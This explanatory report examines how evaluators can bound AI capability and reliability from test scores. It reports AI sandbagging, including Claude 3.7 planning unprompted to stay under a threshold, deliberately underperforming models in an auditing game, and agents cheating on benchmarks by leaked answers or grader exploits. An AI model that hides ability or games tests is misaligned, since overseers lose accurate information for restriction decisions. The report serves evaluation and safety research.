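The example is about a system's propensities, but the same logic applies to hiding ability. A system that recognises a capability test can choose its score, no matter how many questions the test has.

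### Telling hiding from weakness

Evaluators might hope to tell from the pattern of scores whether an AI is hiding its capabilities. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* tests this idea in a simulation. An agent gets 50 tasks and chooses one of five actions on each. Evaluators score the danger of each result from 0 to 90. The most dangerous action averages 78.4 and the least dangerous averages 2.4. The agent's reward equals this score, so it prefers dangerous actions. If its total reaches a set limit, the evaluators shut it down and it loses the reward it has gained. If it stays under the limit, it can later act freely without supervision.

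Choosing the most dangerous action every time would produce a total of about 3,900. With a limit of 1,000, the optimal agent takes that action for roughly the first five to ten tasks and then mixes in weaker ones. With a limit of 200, it switches to the least dangerous action sooner and sticks to it more closely.

The statistical test compares two explanations of the scores: either the agent is following the optimal plan for hiding, or it is weak and always takes the least dangerous action. The test could distinguish them almost perfectly with a limit of 500, but was almost useless with a limit of 100, even if the agent expected only a fairly short period of freedom afterwards. Under a strict limit, a capable agent has so little room to show its ability that it looks just like a weak one.

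An elicitation allowance could have the same unwelcome effect. If evaluators lower the restriction cut-off from 57 to 47, a system hiding its capability has to appear weaker to avoid restriction. However, the simulated agent has no competence threshold to reach, whereas a system also seeking a permission would not get it if it appeared that weak.

The paper suggests keeping agents from knowing how strict the limit is. A published rule would make that hard, because developers and systems would know exactly where the cut-offs are. The statistical test also needs a good model of how a hiding agent behaves, and an agent that knew about the test could hide in some other way.

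### Whether models hide ability and can hit a target

Kovařík and colleagues reproduce the reasoning of Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model, on a biology test whose documentation stated that high performance would prevent deployment. The model planned to give some wrong answers to stay under a 50% threshold while still showing some knowledge, much as a system aiming for the clear band would. It then decided that the exercise was probably a test of its ethics and submitted the correct answers. The example shows that a model can come up with this strategy unprompted.

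Models also hide ability when told to. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an experiment in which models took MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and were then told to reach particular lower scores. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were more susceptible to sandbagging. Such experiments are better evidence of whether a developer could lower a model's score than of whether the model would do so on its own.

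Evidence on what models do without such instructions is harder to interpret. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 1,052 invented scenarios and used another AI model to judge their answers and reasoning. In the scenarios about gaming evaluations, the share of cases the judge flagged ranged from 12.7% (glm-5) to 78.0% (Qwen3-235B). These figures show how often the judge found signs of strategic behaviour, not how much test scores fell. Newer models generally did much better across all types of scenario, but the researchers can't say whether this is because they behave better or because they recognise tests better.

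One proposed way to catch sandbagging comes from clinical psychology. A patient who scores significantly below chance on a test must know the right answers and be avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) looked for this pattern in small language models told to underperform, and found that they favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. None of the 12 combinations in the pilot scored significantly below chance. The method would be of little use against clear-band gaming anyway, since a system aiming for 55% has no need to score below chance.

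To hit a target score, a system needs a rough estimate of its own ability. A system that can score 65 and is aiming for 55 should deliberately fail about 15% of the questions it could answer. If it estimates its ability at 85, it will fail about 35% of them and score 42. To land between 53 and 57, its estimate must be within about two and a half points of its true ability.

Models in 2025 were far less accurate than that. In *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict their success on short Python tasks before trying them, then used the predictions to simulate sandbagging. The target was GPT-4.1's score, and an alarm went off if a model scored below Llama Scout, the weakest model tested. Every model overestimated its own success, fell short of the target and set off the alarm. Claude Opus 4's simulated score was below even GPT-4o-mini's.

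The researchers calculated these results from the models' stated confidence, so no model tried to hide anything. They also had to switch off extended reasoning, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before making its prediction. With reasoning on, a system might judge its chances better.

Their follow-up paper, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), added GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All the models were still overconfident, but successive Claude models were less so. In one experiment, models could accept or decline nine coding jobs in a row, each chosen to give them an even chance of success. They earned a dollar for each success and lost one for each failure. By the fifth job, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to accept only about half of them, although its stated chances of success were still too high. A system that sees its results during a test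 might correct its aim in the same way.

Overconfidence also doesn't hinder a system that can solve every question, because it is right to expect success and can choose how many to get wrong. Astra's 100% on ExploitBench would put it in that position on that test. Barkan and colleagues therefore recommend including questions that are far too hard for the models, because a system that overrates itself will then undershoot the score it is aiming for.

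None of this protects evaluators from a dishonest developer. A developer can privately measure a model's full ability and then adjust the model's behaviour until it gets the score the developer wants, whether or not the model knows what it can do. Barkan and colleagues expect that sandbagging with human help could be very difficult to detect.

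## Building an upper bound that a system cannot lower by underperforming

A coding agent that breaks into a test server has shown that it can do so, unless it had already seen the solution. If an agent fails, it may lack the ability, but poor tools, a refusal or deliberate failure could also explain the result. A test score by itself therefore supports only a lower bound on ability. To get an upper bound, evaluators must allow for bad luck, which they can calculate, and they need some reason beyond the scores to believe that the system did as well as it could.

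Bad luck is the easier part. Suppose a system attempts 20 hacking tasks and solves none of them. The margin formula for independent questions is no use here, because at a score of zero it gives a margin of zero. But a system that can solve a share p of such tasks will fail all 20 with probability (1 − p)^20, and the 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%.

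After twenty straight failures, a system could still plausibly succeed about one time in seven, which may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. Lowering the upper bound to 1% takes about 300 straight failures.

All of this assumes the system was trying. If evaluators can show only that it really tried on a random half of the tasks, they have to double the bound to 28%. If it might have tried on only one task in ten, the bound passes 100% and the test rules nothing out. Adding tasks doesn't help against a system that fails them all on purpose, because its upper bound would just keep falling, to 0.15% after 2,000 tasks.

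### From a test result to a bound on risk

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post by an AI safety non-profit, sets out what evaluators have to argue before they can treat a test result as an upper bound. It divides the work into four steps, and its example is a model that might sabotage its developer's software:

1. Choose a risk metric, such as the number of backdoors (hidden ways in) that the model inserts into company code.
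2. Build a proxy task that resembles the dangerous one. Here, researchers write programming problems in which the model tries to slip a backdoor past the monitoring.
3. Elicit. A red team, people who play the attacker, prompts the model to carry out the most promising attacks.
4. Extrapolate from the proxy to the real metric, using statistics and game theory to estimate conservatively how many backdoors the model might insert in actual use.

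Elicitation has to cover two dangers. One is that outsiders will get more out of the model than the evaluators did. Redwood Research treats this mainly as a comparison of labour and skill. It argues, for example, that a red team of 100 full-time contractors is probably larger and more skilled than all the lone terrorists it stands in for. Prompting and training methods keep improving, so the developer has to repeat the tests. Repeating them works only while the model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can still respond if the model's abilities grow.

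The other danger is that the model held back in the test and will do better in real use without anyone's help. Evaluators can start by prompting a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has trained to comply with every request. This should overcome a general reluctance to do harmful things, as long as the training included some dangerous tasks. It may not work on a model that holds back on only a few important tasks, because the training might not have included them.

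Redwood Research thought models at the time were barely capable of such targeted sandbagging, so prompting would be enough for the time being. That assumption looks weaker now, because Claude 3.7 worked out a plan, without being asked, to stay below 50% on a biology test. The alternative to prompting is to fine-tune the model (train it further) on the dangerous task.

### When fine-tuning removes underperformance

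Fine-tuning can only correct behaviour that occurs during training, so it can stop a model from holding back on the test only if the model also holds back on the training tasks. If evaluators had thousands of dangerous tasks, they could split them at random and be fairly confident that this condition holds. Redwood Research imagines a developer with only ten, five for training and five for testing. If the model holds back only on the task that involves colluding with other AI systems, and that task is in the test set, training won't correct the behaviour.

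Evaluators may also keep the two sets apart deliberately, because training on a dangerous task can teach the model a skill it didn't have. A model may also recognise text that it wrote, so it could imitate a human's demonstrations faithfully during training and then hold back when it sees its own text in the test. Redwood Research suggests inserting human passages into the model's output at irregular intervals, so that the model can't predict whether human text or its own will come next.

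Training must also penalize underperformance. If people grade the model's attempts, they must be able to tell a full effort from a poor one. If the model learns from demonstrations, the demonstrations must be as good as anything it could do in real use. Both become difficult when a model is better than its teachers or works differently. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, so training such an agent to work like a human might make it worse.

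Even then, the training has to remove the behaviour. Redwood Research expects it often will, since "don't hold back" is a simple lesson and a handful of examples is enough to stop a model refusing requests. But good demonstrations are expensive, and a handful may not always be enough. Rare sandbagging barely affects a model's average performance in training, so it could survive. This matters if success at any one of many tasks would be dangerous.

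Reinforcement learning has a further weakness called exploration hacking. The training rewards a model's better attempts, so it can't reinforce a successful strategy that the model never tries. People can often get around this by telling the model which strategy to try.

According to Redwood Research, how well elicitation works is ultimately a messy empirical question. Researchers can investigate it by testing whether elicitation recovers a hidden ability they already know a model has.

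### The auditing game

Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, ran this kind of check as a contest. A red team prepared five language models, two of which deliberately performed below their ability on at least one test, while the other three did not. A blue team of three or four people had to find the sandbaggers. The tests covered reasoning, programming, science questions, noughts and crosses, and capture-the-flag hacking. A secret trigger in the prompt restored each sandbagger's full performance, so the red team knew how far each one was underperforming.

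In phase one, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. In phase two, it had 80 more person-hours and could also train the models. A classification counted as correct if the team put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for a sandbagger, or at 50% or less for an honest model.

| Model | Truth | Blue team's probability, phase one | Blue team's probability, phase two |
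|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The blue team got one model right in phase one and two in phase two. After phase one, it wrote that Cedar was the only model it was confident should be deployed. The rules rewarded confidence, so its stated probabilities were likely more extreme than its real beliefs, but it was still suspicious of the wrong models.

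Several things misled the team. Cedar's wrong answers looked like the mistakes of a model that was really weak. Yew was a small honest model padded to look like a large one, so the team expected more of it and found its failures suspicious. An AI agent that read Baobab's transcripts thought its 49.9% score on the science questions might mean it was aiming for the middle. A system aiming for a clear band would behave that way, but Baobab was performing as well as it could. The measurements of internal activity did point to Cedar, but the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

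The blue team fine-tuned Cedar on one correct solution to a problem from each of several tests, and Cedar's scores rose above even the level that the secret trigger restored. Training Oak on other tasks had no effect on its hacking score, and the team ran out of time before it could train Oak on the hacking tasks, so it lost on Oak. When the researchers tried this after the game, a single demonstration raised Oak's hacking score by about 35 percentage points.

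Honest models also improved after training. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and an honest reference model gained 10 points on some of the reasoning tasks. A higher score after training was therefore poor evidence that a model had been underperforming on purpose.

### Removing underperformance without detecting it

The two-bound rule hardly depends on why a score rose. If one demonstration raises a system's score from 48 to 58, evaluators should base the upper bound on 58, whether the system was sandbagging or had merely misunderstood the format. Taylor and colleagues similarly recommend that developers concentrate on removing possible sandbagging for now, while research on detecting it continues. Detection would still be useful because catching a system hiding one ability gives evaluators a reason to distrust its other results.

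Basing the upper bound on the trained score also removes the incentive to hide ability. The disciplined system from earlier has a true capability of 65 but escaped restriction by scoring 55, with margins of 3. If evaluators train a copy on a correct demonstration and the copy scores 65, the upper bound rises from 58 to 68, which is above the danger threshold. If the original system hides more ability and scores 45, the trained copy still scores 65, so the upper bound stays at 68. But the lower bound, which should come from the version that customers will use, falls from 52 to 42, and the system loses its permission.

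The method tends to overestimate capability. The blue team trained each model for many rounds and kept the version with the best test score, which favours lucky results. Some of the gains also came from what models learned during training. The opponent at noughts and crosses always played the same way, so a model could do well by replaying the moves in the demonstration, and most models' scores rose dramatically, many to nearly 100%. Training raised Oak's hacking score by 35 points, while its trigger restored only 13. An overestimate is safer than an underestimate in an upper bound, but it can lead evaluators to restrict a harmless system.

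The bigger worry is that the method might fail on a system that sandbags for its own reasons. Taylor and colleagues built models to underperform, and their full capabilities may be easier to elicit than those of a model that reasons about when to hold back and resists attempts to prevent it from doing so. A model could also perform well whenever it suspects it is in training and underperform elsewhere. But if a model had to think through its strategy, its reasoning might reveal the sandbagging.

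The method was also tested on very few models. Both sandbaggers in the main game came from the same base model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and a practice game added only two more. By the same arithmetic as for the 20 hacking tasks, no failures in four attempts gives a 95% upper bound of 53% on the failure rate, assuming future sandbaggers resemble these four.

Evaluators also can't always use the method, because it requires correct demonstrations of the same kind of task as the test, and these may not exist for open-ended research. Demonstrations from another model might disrupt a reasoning model's thinking. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests doesn't require such demonstrations, but it brought out no hidden ability in the auditing game.

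### Putting a number on the elicitation allowance

It is useful to split the elicitation allowance in two. Let r be the number of points that the evaluators' best elicitation adds to this system's ordinary score, and let s cover whatever ability that elicitation may still have missed. Then

U = x + r + s + sampling margin.

Evaluators measure r separately for each system. When a system hides ability and training restores it, x falls and r rises by the same amount, so U does not change. With a flat allowance, U falls with x. A flat allowance also restricts some harmless systems, such as the one with an honest score of 48 in the earlier example. With a measured r, if training adds nothing to that system's score and evaluators set s at 3, its upper bound with a sampling margin of 3 is 54, and it stays unrestricted.

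The value of s has to come from stress tests on models with known hidden abilities. Oak provides one data point for evaluators who can only use prompts. In phase one, prompting raised its hacking score by 8 points, which was 5 less than the 13 points from its secret trigger and 27 less than the 35 points from training. Prompting was even less informative for Cedar, since it helped some honest models more than it helped Cedar. Evaluators who can't train a model would therefore need a large s, while those who can might need only a small one.

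They would also need many more stress tests. If they set s to the largest shortfall they have seen, they need to test 59 sandbagging models to be 95% confident that s covers at least 95% of similar models, because 0.95^59 is just under 5%. With only four models, they could be 95% confident only that s covers at least 47%.

The 10-point gains in the auditing game give a rough idea of how much capability ordinary prompting can miss in honest models. Ten points is the whole threshold gap in the running example. The gains varied by model and test, so evaluators shouldn't treat 10 points as a constant.

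Sometimes evaluators know that elicitation was weak but not how weak. In early 2026, Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 could time harmful actions strategically. According to thezvi, the model was so "under-elicited" that the company lost confidence in the result, and it had no alternative test. thezvi would assume that future models have the ability. The two-bound rule supports the same assumption, because if nobody can defend a value for s, the upper bound can't be below the danger threshold. Elicitation also doesn't help when a test is too easy. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes this problem for Opus 4.6 on METR's programming tasks.

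Anthropic also had another AI model look for sandbagging or refusals in 1,000 transcripts from Opus 4.6's dangerous-capability tests. The company thought it unlikely that the model would sandbag without its reasoning ever mentioning it. thezvi doubts this will hold for future models, and Cedar shows that a model can underperform without leaving suspicious transcripts.

Anthropic once required itself to spend 1% of computing power on elicitation and to keep a sixfold buffer between current models and a danger threshold, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The company dropped both requirements in October 2024, saying that specific methods go out of date and that the science of evaluation was too immature to predict the right buffer with confidence. A buffer stated as a multiple is also hard to use as a margin, because evaluators can't convert it into points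 on a test unless they know how quickly scores rise as models grow.

### Claude Opus 4 and "sufficiently far below"

Anthropic replaced the numbers with the margin in words described earlier. It explained that a model needed stronger safeguards even if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was "sufficiently far below" a danger threshold.

The company acted on this wording in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the threshold to stay under the ordinary ASL-2 safeguards. Opus 4 did clearly better on some related tasks, and some outside testers said it was qualitatively different from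 any model they had tested. Anthropic applied the stricter ASL-3 safeguards because it couldn't rule out that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need them, though it hadn't established that it was.

Opus 4 still went on general release. The main restriction was a set of classifiers, AI models that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of harmful material, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic could exempt organisations it had vetted. It also tightened security to make the model harder to steal. This was close to the "permitted but restricted" outcome. Anthropic said it might lift the restrictions if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

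Because the restriction was narrow, Anthropic could reasonably impose it while still in doubt, but even narrow restrictions have drawbacks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says in a reply reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the biological safeguards also block a significant amount of legitimate work, and that competitors advertise their own models as more permissive.

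Restrictions can also fail to cover everything they should. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a gap in the classifiers' coverage that lasted from May 2025 until April 2026. A developer can use an upper bound to decide when to impose a safeguard, but someone still has to check that the safeguard is switched on.

### What the 2026 policy requires

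Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the version in force since July no longer ties future dangers to fixed safety levels. For each danger, it recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" that the risk is contained. Anthropic says it can't commit to following all the recommendations unilaterally, but it promises to keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 for the weapons threshold that Opus 4 might have reached.

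The new thresholds differ in how they treat doubt. One is an upper-bound test. It applies to AI systems with extensive access to sensitive assets once it is *plausible* that they could carry out sabotage that greatly raises the odds of a later catastrophe. Another covers automated AI research, and applies if Anthropic *determines* that its models could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost, or that AI progress has sped up dramatically for reasons likely to involve automation. A model that might have crossed this second threshold doesn't automatically count as having done so.

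The policy also allows the argument about sabotage to rely heavily on what models can't do, at least while the risk is only plausible. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, takes this approach. It first claims that the models it covers are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and later lists as a limitation that these capabilities might be stronger than the company believes. The report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from very low in February.

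METR reviewed that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that the report's methods would detect a higher level of risk. The review was fairly lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, although it made no redactions.

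If limited capability is the main reason to think a model is safe, the safety case is only as good as the upper bound on that capability. The case would weaken with each more capable model, even if the models' intentions never changed. The upper bound is also the part of the case that a misaligned model would have most reason to distort, by deliberately failing tests of its ability to deceive.

METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. If that threshold were T_D, the plausibility of a crossing would be enough for the two-bound rule to require a restriction.

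## Building a lower bound that supports trust

A company that lets an agent merge code unattended is relying on how well the agent will do on tasks that nobody has chosen yet. The lower bound L has to describe that performance. A test score can overstate it because the agent had access to the answers, because it exploited a flaw in the scoring, or because the test was easier than the job. The reliability discount covers these gaps. Like the elicitation allowance, it has a part that evaluators can measure and a part that they have to estimate:

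L = x − h − q − sampling margin.

Here h is the number of points that auditors remove after examining the test runs, and q covers inflation they missed and any drop between the test and real use.

### Passes that the agent did not earn

Leaked answers affect many public tests. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes two coding models, reports that agents could cheat on all four of its agent benchmarks by finding solutions in the leftover version history of the task files or by searching the web. After removing the history, the developers checked the runs with an AI judge and by hand and found no significant cheating. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that downloaded the published version of the exact test file it was working on. Its answer then contained the expected values from that file.

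METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation looks for such runs. METR gives an agent six attempts at each task, for a total of about 1,000 runs. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, then several people review them and settle the scores. The evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. The explanation doesn't include scores from before and after the review, so it doesn't show how much the review changes them.

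Auditors also need a rule for what counts as cheating. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of engineering work, counts an exploit attempt only if the agent's commands show its purpose, for example by editing the program that collects the results. The agent doesn't need to have stated its intention, because the amount of visible reasoning varies widely between models. AI reviewers read every run, and each counted finding is checked by hand.

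Measured rates of cheating suggest how large the correction can be. An audit of PostTrainBench, a test in which agents train other models, found that 11 of 90 runs had cheated by training on test questions or using a forbidden model. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and the share of runs that its judges classed as cheating ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi's figure is partly misleading because more than half of its runs produced no experiments. Among the runs that did, the rate was 46.8%. Prompts that stressed valid results did not reliably reduce cheating. Because the tasks were designed to tempt agents to cheat, BAITBENCH's rates are probably much higher than those on an ordinary test.

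A modest correction can change a decision. Suppose a system scores 58% on a 400-question test, which gives a lower bound of 53.9% and is enough for permission at a competence threshold of 50%. If auditors find that six percentage points came from cheating and rescore those answers as failures, the score drops to 52% and the lower bound to 47.9%, so the system loses the permission.

The auditors may have missed some cheating too. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) ran an automatic judge on the PostTrainBench runs, which flagged 10 of the 11 cheating runs. With so few runs, the 95% lower bound on the judge's detection rate is only 64%. If auditors catch 64% of unearned points, the six points they found imply about 9.4 in total, so q has to cover another 3.4 and the lower bound becomes 44.5.

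Scoring an exploited task as a failure may underestimate the agent, which might have solved the task honestly without the shortcut, but this is the right way to err when deciding whether to grant a permission. For the upper bound, evaluators should count the task as a pass, as OpenAI does with refusals, or rerun it with the shortcut removed. The permission and restriction decisions then use different scores, which widens any dead zone.

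Some exploits are themselves evidence of danger. In an early version of *Incident-Arena* (2026), which tests agents on repairing faults, an agent found a way to run its own code on the machine that graded it. This is quite good evidence that the agent can hack, though it is no evidence that it can repair faults.

*Incident-Arena* also separates attempted exploits from those that earned a reward. Only the rewarded ones inflate the score, but a customer should also care about the failed attempts, since an agent that tries to deceive a grader may try to deceive an employer. Subtracting points from a capability score is a poor way to account for that propensity, and a customer might reasonably refuse the permission whatever the score.

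### When the test is easier than the job

Scores earned honestly can also be too high. METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than most paid work, because they are self-contained and a computer can score them. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

Each class of work also needs its own lower bound, because a model's success rate can vary widely between classes. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 507 office tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 68.6% of attempts at the retail tasks, 8.3% at the car insurance tasks, and 32.1% overall. A lower bound based on the overall rate would be needlessly low for retail and far too high for insurance.

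*Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) calculates that if auditors sample an agent's work at random, a separate guarantee for tasks that make up 1% of that work takes an audit a hundred times as large as one that samples only those tasks. Auditors can avoid most of the extra sampling if they know in advance which tasks belong to the rare class and can test them directly.

### How many successes it takes

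The sampling margin is a bigger obstacle when a permission requires high reliability. Evaluators need 59 straight successes on independent tasks to show 95% reliability with 95% confidence, by the same arithmetic as for the stress tests on sandbagging models. To show 99% reliability with the same confidence, they need 299. If the system fails once, they need 93 and 473 tasks respectively.

A score of 45 out of 50 is 90%, but it supports a lower bound on reliability of only about 80%. The approximate margin formula used so far would give 83%, which is too high because the formula becomes less accurate as scores approach 100%. When reliability is high, evaluators should use the exact binomial calculation, as deVadoss does.

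Good systems also often fail short tests. A system that is 99% reliable has only a 55% chance of completing 59 tasks without a failure. A test of 181 tasks that allows up to four failures gives the same assurance of 95% reliability, and the same system would pass it 96% of the time. Developers who are confident in their systems should therefore want longer tests.

Faulty tasks cause more trouble at these levels, since one wrongly marked failure can ruin a perfect record. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* describes an agent that wrote all seven requested tests, and they all passed, but it put them in a new file when the scoring rules required an existing one. METR cites the same concern as one reason it publishes time horizons at 50% and 80% success but not at 99%. A 99% horizon would also require many more tasks.

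Repeating the same tasks is a poor substitute for adding new ones. Li and colleagues ran each of their 507 tasks 20 times, for 10,140 attempts per model. The standard error on Claude Opus 5's score of 66.5% was 1.9 points. It would have been about 0.5 if the attempts had been independent, but the model tends to succeed or fail on the same tasks each time. A single attempt at each task would have given a standard error of about 2.1, so the other 9,633 attempts hardly improved the estimate of the average, though they were useful for measuring consistency.

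Developers can also pass by luck if they retake the test. A system that is exactly 95% reliable has about a 5% chance of passing the 59-task test. If its developer submits 14 slightly different versions that are no better, there is about an even chance that at least one will pass. deVadoss analyses one remedy, halving the permitted chance of a false pass with each attempt. To keep the total below 5%, the first attempt must then require 72 straight successes and the second 86. This preserves the guarantee, but after enough attempts the test becomes almost impossible to pass.

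### One success or every success

Suppose an agent completes a task 70% of the time and its attempts are independent. In five attempts, it has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.3⁵) but only a 17% chance of succeeding every time (0.7⁵). An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, whereas a company that lets the agent handle its refunds needs nearly all of them to be right.

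This can create a dead zone even if evaluators know the agent's ability exactly. Suppose an agent counts as dangerous if it has a 95% chance of at least one success in five attempts, and trustworthy if it has a 95% chance of succeeding in all five. It needs a success rate of at least about 45% per attempt to meet the first standard and 99% to meet the second. With T_D at 45 and T_C at 99, the threshold gap is −54 points, and the agent at 70% is correctly both restricted and refused the permission.

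The gap is that wide only if the dangerous task and the useful one are equally hard, and if harm needs just one success. An attacker whose first failure sets off an alarm may not get another try. Delegated work can also tolerate failures, since a programmer with reliable checks can run an agent five times and keep a version that works.

Checking is harder in office work. Li and colleagues found that many failed attempts ended normally after the agent had made valid changes to the company's records. On average, about 10% of failures involved changes that left the records in the wrong state, sometimes while the agent reported success. If the agent has already refunded the wrong person, the customer can't simply discard the attempt.

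Researchers measure the two standards with pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) gives the usual way to estimate them from m attempts at a task, c of them successful:

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from m. The formulas give the share of these groups of k attempts that contain at least one success, or only successes, and evaluators then average the result over all tasks.

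The difference is large in recent tests of agents. *Bank-World* (2026) gave three models eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks. The last row of the table comes from Li and colleagues' office tasks.

| Model | Attempts per task | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok (banking) | 8 | 80% | 4% |
| Gemini (banking) | 8 | 76% | 0% |
| Opus (banking) | 8 | 68% | 24% |
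| Qwen3.8-27B (office tasks) | 20 | 89% | 11% |

Grok solved the most banking tasks at least once, but Opus was by far the most consistent. The ranking is shaky because there were only 25 tasks, but it shows that the model that can solve the most tasks need not be the one to trust. Coding agents are also inconsistent, even over fewer attempts. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), their scores were two to three times higher on pass@3 than on pass^3.

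*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) calculates pass^k for an agent that rebooks flights by raising its average success rate to the power k. This works for a single task but can be very inaccurate for a whole benchmark. Claude Opus 5's average of 66.5% raised to the power of 20 is about 0.03%, yet its measured pass^20 was 47.5%. It completed nearly half of the tasks every time, so a customer might be able to find a class of work that it does dependably. But 20 successes out of 20 on one task support a lower bound of only 86% for that task, and anyone who selects the tasks with the best results should test the agent again on new ones.

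Neither measure shows what an agent could do with better elicitation. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that pass@k measures the current system over repeated attempts and does not bound its performance after further training.

### The IDx-DR trial

Medical regulators have already had to decide when an AI system may work without an expert checking each result. IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. In 2018, it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in any field of medicine.

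*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the trial behind that decision. It enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, where staff with four hours of training took the photographs. Specialists at an independent centre graded separate, more detailed images without seeing the system's results. A contractor locked the software before the trial and kept the manufacturer away from it, which ruled out some of the tricks that inflate AI benchmark scores.

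The trial measured sensitivity, the share of people with more than mild disease whom the system flagged, and specificity, the share of everyone else whom it cleared. Each measure had two preset thresholds.

| Measure | Formal test: rule out | Performance goal | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Below 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity | Below 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

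The lower end of the interval cleared both thresholds for specificity, but only the 75% threshold for sensitivity. The paper reports that the system exceeded the 85% sensitivity goal, but only the point estimate did. Under the two-bound rule, IDx-DR would earn the permission if T_C were 75% and fail if T_C were 85%. Such a rule therefore has to specify the threshold and whether the point estimate or the lower bound must reach it.

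The lower threshold was practical because it required fewer patients. The planners assumed a true sensitivity of 85% and calculated that they would need 149 people with the disease to rule out 75%. The analysis included 198. With the same result of 87.2%, raising the lower end of the interval to 85% would have required almost 900 people with the disease.

The researchers handled missing evidence in the trial much as auditors should handle tainted runs. Forty participants lacked complete specialist grading. When the researchers assumed that the system was wrong about all of them, sensitivity fell to 80.7%, with a lower limit of 76.7%, still above 75%.

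The results also show how much performance can depend on test conditions. An almost identical system had achieved 97% sensitivity on a laboratory set of images, about ten points more than in the clinics. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test on 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital, where the system graded only 63.4% of them. In the trial, the system had returned a result for 96.1% of the participants whom the specialists could grade. The hospital did not let staff retake rejected photographs or use drops to widen patients' pupils, both of which the trial had allowed. A lower bound from the trial would be little help to a clinic working under the hospital's conditions.

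### Who grants autonomy on a lower bound

A later eye-screening system, AEYE-DS, came closer to the two-bound rule. According to the manufacturer's summary, which the medical-software firm Innolitics reproduces, the lower bound itself had to reach the goal. The system detected the disease in 53 of the 57 people who had it, a sensitivity of 93%. The lower bound on sensitivity was 83.3%, above the goal of 82%, and the lower bound on specificity was 88.2%, above the goal of 87%.

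The FDA has not applied this as a fixed rule. A version of AEYE-DS that used two photographs of each eye missed the specificity goal, with a lower bound of 85.2%, but the device's instructions still allowed it. The manufacturer argued that the extra errors would only lead to some unnecessary eye examinations. In 2024, the agency cleared AEYE-DS for a handheld camera after two studies in which the lower bounds on sensitivity were 79% and 80% (FDA, 2024). The regulation for these devices, quoted in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, requires confidence intervals but sets no minimum for them. New systems gain clearance by showing that they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market, as the FDA found for iPredict-DR in July (FDA, 2026).

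It is unclear whether any AI developer requires a stated lower bound before it gives a coding or office agent more autonomy. In software, people still approve almost every merge, and AI developers can decide how much autonomy an agent gets as a product decision, without tying it to a test result. Benchmarks usually lead with the average success rate, which is a point estimate.

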